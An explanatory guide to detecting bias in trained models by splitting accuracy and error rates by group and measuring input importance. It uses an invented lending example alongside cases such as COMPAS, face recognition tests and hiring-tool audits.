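# Detecting Bias in Trained Models by Splitting Accuracy and Measuring Input Importance

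## What bias in a model means and the two ways of looking for it

A trained model is biased if it serves some groups of people worse than others, or if it bases its outputs on information it shouldn't use. Average performance is a poor guide to either problem. A credit model can be right about most applicants and still reject creditworthy people from one minority far more often than those from other groups. Developers, auditors and journalists look for bias in two main ways. They split the model's accuracy and error rates by group, and they measure how strongly each input affects the output.

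### Terms and a running example

A trained model is a mathematical rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. Each case has inputs (or features), which are the information the model receives, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. For a lender, the inputs might include an applicant's income, and the label is whether the borrower repaid. A model can memorise the cases used to train it, so developers measure performance only on labelled cases they kept out of training, called the held-out test set.

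Many models produce a score, such as a 65% probability of repayment, which a decision threshold turns into a yes or no. An applicant who scores 65% gets the loan if the threshold is 60% but not if it is 70%. Moving the threshold changes who is refused even though the model stays the same, so an error rate always depends on both the model and the threshold.

Most of the worked numbers from here on come from an invented lender that tests its model on 10,000 applicants from two groups, A and B. The groups could represent any division by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which unequal treatment is a concern. The model's inputs are income, years at the current address, and a postcode index, a single number representing the applicant's neighbourhood. Group is not an input. The lender approves the applicants the model predicts will repay.

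| | Applicants | Repaid | Did not repay | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 7,600 | 2,400 | 76% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, which here means that the person repaid. The example assumes the lender knows how all 10,000 cases turned out. Real lenders seldom do, because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

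The model's overall accuracy is 84.2%, or 8,420 correct decisions and 1,580 mistakes. That is about eight percentage points better than approving everybody, which would be correct 76% of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show how the mistakes are divided between the groups. In the most extreme case, all 1,580 would be in group B, and the model would still be 84.2% accurate overall while being 100% accurate for group A and 21% accurate for group B.

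### Three senses of bias

The word "bias" has no fixed meaning. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, argue that it makes sense only relative to a chosen goal or reference and is not an objective property of a system. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the widely used software package Fairlearn, avoids the word when describing what the package does and classifies harms to people instead. For testing, it helps to separate three meanings, because a model can be biased in one sense but not another.

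One kind of bias is lower accuracy for a group, meaning that the model's predictions differ from the true labels more often for that group than for others. Fairlearn calls the result a quality-of-service harm and gives face recognition as an example. The product works less well for part of the public, even though nobody has been denied a job or a loan.

Unequal decisions are a separate concern, about how a lender, employer or school distributes something people want. Fairlearn's term for the harms involved is "allocation harms". Accuracy does not remove them. Even with a perfect model, the lender would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and someone who thinks the groups have an equal claim to credit would still object.

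Bias can also mean reliance on an input that should not count. A lender that marked applicants down for their race would be open to criticism even if accuracy and approval rates were the same for every group. Deleting race from the data is not enough to rule out this bias, because other inputs can act as proxies, which carry information about the sensitive attribute. In the lending example, the postcode index is the most likely proxy. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses the term "equal treatment" for the strict standard that a model's internal logic must not depend on group membership, directly or indirectly.

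### Three fairness criteria

Researchers have proposed many formal criteria for comparing groups, and three come up often. In the formulas below, Y is the label (1 if the person repays, 0 if not), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval), S is the score and G is the group. The vertical bar means "among those with".

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate, the share receiving the favourable decision, in each group:

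P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Anyone can check this criterion without knowing the true outcomes, which is part of its appeal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it from earlier work. First, a lender could satisfy the criterion by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without malice when the training data contain few people from one group. Second, the criterion rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever base rates differ, as they do in the lending example.

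Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates, so the 6,400 people in group A who repay must have the same chance of approval as the 1,200 in group B who repay. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, so people who do not repay must also have the same chance of approval in both groups. A model that predicts every label correctly meets both conditions. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition on people who repay. Both versions assume the recorded labels are correct, so any problem with the labels also affects the result.

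Calibration by group concerns the score before any threshold turns it into a decision:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g

Among applicants with a score of 70%, about 70% should repay in both group A and group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* why this matters to people who use the score. If a score of 70% meant something different in each group, a loan officer would have a reason to treat two applicants with the same score differently.

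Calibration is still a weak requirement. Suppose the lender gave every member of group A a score of 80% and every member of group B a score of 60%. These scores match the groups' base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 70%, the lender would approve all of group A, including 1,600 people who would default, and refuse all of group B, including 1,200 who would have repaid.

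### Two checks and what each needs

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines disaggregated evaluation as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. It shows which groups the model fails for, and it can also show unequal decisions if the evaluator counts approvals in each group. For each case, the evaluator needs the model's decision or score, the true label, and the person's group. They don't need access to the model itself, which is why outsiders have carried out many of the best-known evaluations.

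Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the decisions, labels and groups, and they proved that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that most people would judge differently. For example, the lender might approve far fewer applicants from group B. The gap might come from income, which many people accept as a reason for refusing credit, or from the postcode index, which many do not. The decisions, labels and groups could be identical in both cases.

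The second check examines what the model relies on by measuring input importance, which is how much an input contributes to the model's output or accuracy. To measure it, a developer usually has to run the model on chosen inputs or examine its internals. The results also need interpretation, because no calculation determines whether years at an address is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Hardt and colleagues used only oblivious tests partly to avoid such judgements, which they thought required subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular inputs.

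Ferrara argues for examining a model's reasoning as well as its results. A model can favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel out in the totals. In the lending example, members of group B might gain from long residence at one address and lose from the postcode index. Approval rates could then match those of group A, but a member of group B who had recently moved house would still lose from the postcode index without gaining from long residence. Importance scores, however, do not show how accurate the model is for each group. A developer who learns from them that income has the most influence on the model's output still does not know whether the model makes more mistakes in group B.

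### From the COMPAS dispute to routine reporting

Comparing results by group is older than machine learning. Researchers argued over quantitative definitions of fair testing in the 1960s and 1970s, largely in response to the US civil rights movement, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and sex. The defining case in machine learning came in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, a product sold by Northpointe that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

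ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It matched the scores to later criminal records and used a new arrest within two years as the label. It counted scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS classes as medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is therefore a person whom COMPAS rated as higher risk but who did not reoffend. The published counts give the following rates.

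| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Overall accuracy differs by only three points between black and white defendants, but the score more often overstates the risk for black defendants and understates it for white defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be rated higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than comparable black defendants to be rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

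Northpointe's answer rested on the last row of the table. People rated higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, a property known as predictive parity. Other critics rejected the analysis outright. The rejoinder *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* blamed faulty statistics and found no demonstration of racial bias in COMPAS. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the same data and confirmed both sets of measurements. The score was approximately calibrated, meaning that people with a given score reoffended at a similar rate in each group, but its error rates were badly unbalanced. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics preferred, did not remove the imbalance.

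Both sides had measured something real, but Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that no imperfect score can satisfy both sides' demands when base rates differ. A recent restatement, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), also concludes that both were right. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing error that had raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when a corrected sample gives 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the original finding still holds, but it does change the base rates and the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, which are the figures Northpointe's side of the argument depends on. Researchers still use the case as a test bed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports biases in both the COMPAS data and the predictions,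 and disputes the common belief that reducing them must lower accuracy.

After COMPAS, reporting results by group spread from journalism into ordinary technical practice. The Gender Shades study of 2018 tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. According to Barocas and colleagues, it found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. That result drew attention to intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard document to accompany a model, with results for groups defined by one attribute and for intersectional groups. For many years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published only aggregate error rates for commercial face recognition. In 2019 it released a breakdown by race, sex, age and country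 of birth.

The calculation is now easy. Fairlearn takes a standard accuracy or error measure and returns its value for each group, the highest and lowest values, and the gap between them. It is harder to find out how often companies run such tests on their own products. Barocas and colleagues observed in 2021 that development teams had produced comparatively few of the well-known evaluations, perhaps because companies do not usually publish their own.

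## Splitting accuracy and error rates by group

Before software can calculate error rates for each group, the evaluator has to choose a question, the groups, the test cases and the type of error to count. Different choices can lead two careful evaluations of the same model to opposite conclusions.

### Setting up the evaluation

Barocas and colleagues start with the evaluation's goal, which may be to establish that a gap exists or to find its cause. The evaluation may cover specific people the system has already assessed, as ProPublica's did, or anyone it might assess in future. Confirmatory evaluations test a hypothesis stated in advance and account for everything else that could affect performance, while exploratory ones look for gaps that deserve a stricter test. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known evaluations are exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

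Evaluators next choose which groups to compare. Race, sex and age are common starting points, partly because a model that performs poorly for a group can add to disadvantages the group already faces. Race and gender are social categories, so evaluators would ideally ask people which group they belong to, but many datasets don't include this information. Some evaluators of face recognition use skin tone instead, because they can label it from a photograph, although it corresponds only loosely to race.

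Evaluators can also split results by non-demographic variables, such as lighting, glasses or the recording device. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, split results by device in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of face-search software for the UK police. The testers photographed about 400 volunteers with a studio camera, a smartphone and an ordinary digital camera, and the volunteers took selfies on a second phone. The software then searched for each person in a database of about 180,000 images. Its best match was correct for all 283 studio photographs, 1,133 of 1,135 smartphone photographs, all 1,080 digital camera photographs and 1,014 of 1,015 selfies. The device made almost no difference, but the split would have shown if one camera's dark or blurred images were causing more errors.

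Test cases can come from an existing dataset, the web, the system's own records or volunteers. The system's records reflect the people it serves, but they may include few members of small groups and may not say who belongs to which group. Recruiting volunteers solves both problems but costs much more. The evaluator also has to check how the cases entered the dataset. For example, a system has to detect a face before it can identify it, so a test that uses only photographs in which software has already detected a face will miss everyone whose face the software failed to detect.

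Something other than group membership may explain a gap. In its 2019 tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for black or white people. Its report noted that the cause might be differences in how much time had passed between the photographs. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such factors:

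- Use test data that resemble real conditions and accept that the cause of a gap may remain unclear.
- Hold the factor constant, for example by testing everyone in good light. This can hide a problem, because poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin.
- Vary the factor deliberately and report every combination. This gives the most conclusive results but needs the most data.

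The choice of metric depends on whom each error harms. If a face recognition system controls the door to a workplace, a false positive lets in a stranger, which harms the employer, while a false negative locks out an employee. The same gap can also look larger when reported as failure rates. Success rates of 99% and 90% look fairly close, but the matching failure rates of 1% and 10% differ by a factor of ten. After choosing a metric, the evaluator calculates it for each group and compares the results as a difference or a ratio, ideally with confidence intervals to show how much chance could have affected them.

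### The lending example

The invented lender's 10,000 decisions divide as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid (true positives) | 5,760 | 900 | 6,660 |
| Refused but would have repaid (false negatives) | 640 | 300 | 940 |
| Approved but did not repay (false positives) | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| Refused and would not have repaid (true negatives) | 1,120 | 640 | 1,760 |
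| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

These counts are enough to calculate the main measures for each group.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 6,880 ÷ 8,000 = 86% | 1,540 ÷ 2,000 = 77% |
| True positive rate | True positives ÷ all who repay | 5,760 ÷ 6,400 = 90% | 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all who do not repay | 480 ÷ 1,600 = 30% | 160 ÷ 800 = 20% |
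| Selection rate | All approvals ÷ all applicants | 6,240 ÷ 8,000 = 78% | 1,060 ÷ 2,000 = 53% |

The overall accuracy of 84.2% is close to group A's because group A makes up four-fifths of the applicants. The model is wrong for 23% of people in group B and 14% in group A.

The true positive rates show that the lender refuses 25% of applicants in group B who would repay, compared with 10% in group A. A creditworthy applicant from group B is therefore two and a half times as likely to be refused. If the lender had approved creditworthy applicants from group B at group A's rate, 180 more of them would have received loans.

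The lender is stricter with group B and turns away a larger share of both its good and bad borrowers, which lowers the group's true positive and false positive rates. An evaluator who looked only at the false positive rate might conclude that the model works better for group B. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so the accuracy gap is only nine percentage points, while the gap in true positive rates is fifteen.

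The model therefore fails demographic parity and both parts of equalized odds. The table contains no scores, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated.

### The four-fifths rule

Group B's selection rate divided by group A's is 53 ÷ 78, or 0.68. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, evaluators divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. It covers employment, so it would not apply to the lender, but the calculation is the same.

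As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply the guidance, adverse impact requires a ratio below 0.8 and also a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. They measure the second part with a z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the groups had the same chance of selection, a gap that large in either direction would appear about 5% of the time. For the lender, p is 73% and z is about 22.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

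Failing the rule doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, but Bommasani and colleagues explain that evidence of adverse impact may be enough to start an investigation under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Another issue is whether a less discriminatory procedure would meet the same business need. A 2025 executive order subjected disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind such cases, to new scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues could not yet tell how this would affect employment policy.

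The ratio has some odd properties. An employer that selected 98% of one group and 80% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.82, although the second group's rejection rate would be ten times as high. Even a perfectly accurate lending model would fail, with a ratio of 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Like demographic parity, the rule doesn't require true outcomes, so evaluators can use it in hiring, where usually nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

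### Error rates in face recognition

According to Barocas and colleagues, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru lacked suitable data for their 2018 Gender Shades study. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers collected official photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The new dataset was roughly balanced by skin tone and gender, and lighting and pose were fairly constant across the photographs. It did not account for age, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution, so the study could not isolate the reason for the high error rates among darker-skinned women. Follow-up research found that the three companies whose programs were tested later reduced the gaps in error rates. One then stopped developing face-based AI, and another announced that it would not sell face recognition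 to US police departments.

Police systems try to identify people rather than classify their gender, so they make different kinds of errors. NIST found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms differed in accuracy between demographic groups. More recent official figures come from a 2025 test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which covered the Cognitec software that police were then using to search the Police National Database.

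In this test, a false positive occurred when the searched person was not in the database but the software returned somebody as a possible match. A true positive occurred when the person was in the database and the software returned the correct image. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns only the matches that score above a threshold.

| Group | Volunteers | False positive rate, threshold 0.7 | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | True positive rate, threshold 0.9 |
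|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, splitting the results by sex gives false positive rates of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Splitting them by ethnicity gives 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Neither split shows that the 5.5% for black people combines a rate of 9.9% for black women with a rate of 0.4% for black men.

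The threshold affects both the size of the gaps between groups and the type of error in which they appear. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the black volunteers. An evaluator who measured only false positives at that threshold would have reported no difference between the groups.

A false positive in this system mainly affects the person whose photograph the software returns, who could become a suspect. Officers review the candidates before acting, but the test did not examine how well they do this. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people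 police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. In a simulation at a threshold of 0.7, black women made up 37% of the best false matches when the searches covered each group equally, but 9% when the mix followed UK arrest figures.

A higher threshold gives investigators fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. But large gaps between groups aren't inevitable. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service found every person in the database, with no false positives in any group, across a range of thresholds.

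The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The testers ran the new software on video of volunteers who had walked past cameras during police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the system recognised 89% of volunteers on the watchlist. The rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for black men, but the differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. With a watchlist of 180,000 images, the system produced seven false alerts, involving three people. At a threshold of 40, the false alert rate was 10.2% for black women and 0.2% for white women, a statistically significant difference.

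The laboratory's verdict also depends on the size of the watchlist, because more images create more chances of a false match. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects a false alert rate for black women of 0.27% with 18,000 images and 0.027% with 1,800. UK police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 0.1% in most situations. The laboratory therefore considers the system inequitable with the larger list but equitable with the smaller one, even though the algorithm is the same.

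NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025, covers many algorithms in a common format. NIST compares images of different people who share one of 50 combinations of region of birth (five regions), age group (five groups) and sex (two). It sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports the best and worst rates and the ratio between them. It also compares how often algorithms fail to match two images of the same person across regions of birth, using photographs from airport immigration desks.

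NIST reports failures to match and false matches separately partly because they tend to have different causes. Failures to match depend strongly on image quality. A camera can underexpose dark skin, overexpose fair skin or be placed at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group. Better lighting could therefore close a gap in failures to match without changing the gap in false matches.

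### Pooled results and results for each position

The hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues shows that a large dataset can pass a bias test overall but fail it in many of its parts. The study uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers. They cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

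Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. An applicant who scores above 0.5 receives a "recommend". On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers treat this as rejection because employers can't review thousands of applications by hand.

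Earlier research from pymetrics had pooled applications for all positions and found no difference large enough to attract legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for black applicants. The lowest rate, for black applicants, is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, well above the 0.8 threshold.

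They then tested each position separately, on the grounds that US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among positive findings to 5%.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
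|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White applicants | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, the affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. Among black applicants, 30.7% had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as a share of black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. If black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have moved forward.

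Splitting the results only by occupational group would have missed most of these failures. The combined ratio for black applicants to management jobs was 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold, even though 14.7% of the individual management positions failed after correction. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

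These results are striking because the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models made mistakes, because they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. They could compare selection rates but not true positive or false positive rates. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. They probably undercounted the affected positions, since about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups. The findings come from one vendor with an unusual screening method and may not apply to software that reads CVs.

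The records also let the researchers follow individuals across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. In a more exact calculation that used each position's own rejection rate, the researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US employers, repeated rejections closely matched the rate expected from independent decisions. Comparing racial groups would not reveal this problem, because the people whom the models repeatedly reject need not share any sensitive attribute.

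### Overall outcomes and individual stages

Hiring usually involves several decisions, and a gap between groups at one stage may not show in the final count. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Staff choose search terms for each vacancy, run them on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit divided this process into seven stages and used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

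The overall result looks fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 93% of men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates look different when the audit separates them by salary and working hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
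| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage in better-paid and full-time jobs, but not in low-paid or part-time work. The middle salary band falls just below 0.8 and the highest just above it, but the two results are too similar to treat one as a failure and the other as a pass. Among age groups, the gap between the sexes was widest for candidates aged 46 to 55, with 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reaching a shortlist.

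The audit also compared registered candidates with Barcelona's workforce. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the workforce but were absent from the records, so a comparison of selection rates could not have included them. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates were rare in the records. Their shortlisting rate was 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, but Galdón-Clavell treats this as only indicative because it is based on 285 records.

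The verdict would also have depended on the year of the audit. The gap between men and women in shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so greater competition may have narrowed the gap without the agency treating women any better.

The gaps could come from the software, the staff or differences between the candidates, and these figures are not enough to determine which. The data contain no information on candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records do not give a gender. TalentClue did not disclose how its software ranks candidates, and the agency kept no record of the search terms its staff used.

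Galdón-Clavell uses the results to criticise New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law covers the tool but not the wider process around it. Galdón-Clavell thinks an audit limited to overall selection rates would have cleared the Barcelona system. The paper cites 2024 research by Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. It also cites a 2025 analysis of 116 public audits, in which Gerchick and colleagues called the audits "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

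Bommasani and colleagues identify a more specific weakness in the city's guidance. It allows a vendor to give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. The same kind of pooling made the pymetrics results look acceptable.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that the law's audits do not detect the disparities they were meant to prevent. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the audits are narrow, because employers have discretion to decide whether the law covers them, and those with poor results have a reason not to publish. A high pass rate among published audits could therefore reflect which employers publish as much as how the auditors calculate. Galdón-Clavell also works at Eticas, an audit firm that has an interest in broader and more frequent audits.

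### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can hide a gap in two ways. First, opposite gaps can cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely recommends them for finance jobs, so the average looks normal. Second, a group can do worse in every position and still do better overall, which is harder to anticipate. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which Giudici and Neelakantan define in *Shapley values and fairness* as a statistical relationship that appears within separate groups of data but disappears or reverses in the combined data.

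Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two positions, with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| Position | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 200 (90%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Finance | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.20 |

Group B's selection rate is lower than group A's for both positions and fails the four-fifths rule both times. Yet group B's overall rate is higher, because 80% of its members applied for the warehouse job, which is easier to get, while most of group A applied for the finance job. The pooled figures mix the tool's treatment of each group with the groups' different choices of position.

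The live face recognition test has a milder version of the same problem. The system recognised between 84% and 93% of volunteers depending on the date, a slightly wider range than that between demographic groups. More black volunteers attended on the date with the highest rate. The National Physical Laboratory notes that this uneven attendance contributed to the differences between groups, so the 94% recognition rate for black men may partly reflect good conditions on that day.

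An evaluator can't avoid the paradox by always choosing the finest split. In the hiring example, separate results for each position make sense because the employer makes a separate decision for each one. But if the employer had steered members of group B towards warehouse work, a table for each position wouldn't show that unfair treatment. Similarly, in the lending example, if approval rates for groups A and B matched within every band of the postcode index, a table split by postcode would show no gap. The lender would still approve 78% of group A and 53% of group B, and the difference would come entirely from how the groups are spread across postcodes.

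## Telling a real difference from chance or a misleading metric

Splitting results more finely leaves fewer people in each group, and a rate measured on a few people can be far from the model's rate over thousands. A gap between groups may therefore be due to chance in who was included in the test set. It may also come from the metric, because some common measures differ between two groups even when the model works equally well for both.

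### How uncertainty grows as groups shrink

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured rate. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new people, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For a proportion p measured on n people, the simplest version is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The invented lender's model is 77% accurate for group B. The table gives the interval around that figure for groups of different sizes.

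| People in the group | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±1.8 points | 75% to 79% |
| 200 | ±5.8 points | 71% to 83% |
| 50 | ±11.7 points | 65% to 89% |
| 10 | ±26.1 points | 51% to 103% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Error rates are less certain than accuracy because each one uses only part of the group. If 30 of 50 people repay, a true positive rate of 75%, calculated from those 30, has a margin of more than 15 points.

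The last row of the table includes an impossible accuracy of 103%, so the simple formula is unsuitable for very small groups. It also fails when the model makes no mistakes, because the margin is then zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by including every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. With z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

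For a model that is right about all ten people it is tested on, this gives a range of 72% to 100%. For the UK police software that identified all 283 studio photographs correctly, it gives 98.7% to 100%.

Other measures, such as AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one), need a more general method, usually the bootstrap. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the group's own test cases, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the metric, repeats the process a few hundred times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap is weakest for small groups. If the model was right about all ten members of a group, every new sample will also be 100% correct. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy,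 Truong and colleagues (2024) found in tests on hospital records that separate bootstrap intervals for each group missed the true value too often, while intervals that pooled information about variability across groups were accurate.

All these methods assume the test cases are independent. Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed a comparison of speech recognition systems that used 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. Snippets from the same speaker tend to have similar error rates, so they provide less information than the same number of snippets from different speakers would. When the researchers first averaged each speaker's results, the intervals became much wider. The averages also did not support the apparent finding from the individual snippets that race and gender together had an effect beyond their separate ones.

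### Testing whether chance explains a gap

The z-test in the hiring study works for proportions in large groups, while a permutation test can handle any metric. The evaluator shuffles the group labels among the people at random, leaving each person's outcome and decision unchanged, and recalculates the gap. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

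*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) showed with a simulation that this simple version can raise too many false alarms. The simulation had two groups of 200 people, one with 80% positive cases and the other with 20%. The model missed 10% of positive cases in both groups, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. The simple permutation test raised one 12.2% of the time, and a basic bootstrap did so 10.8% of the time.

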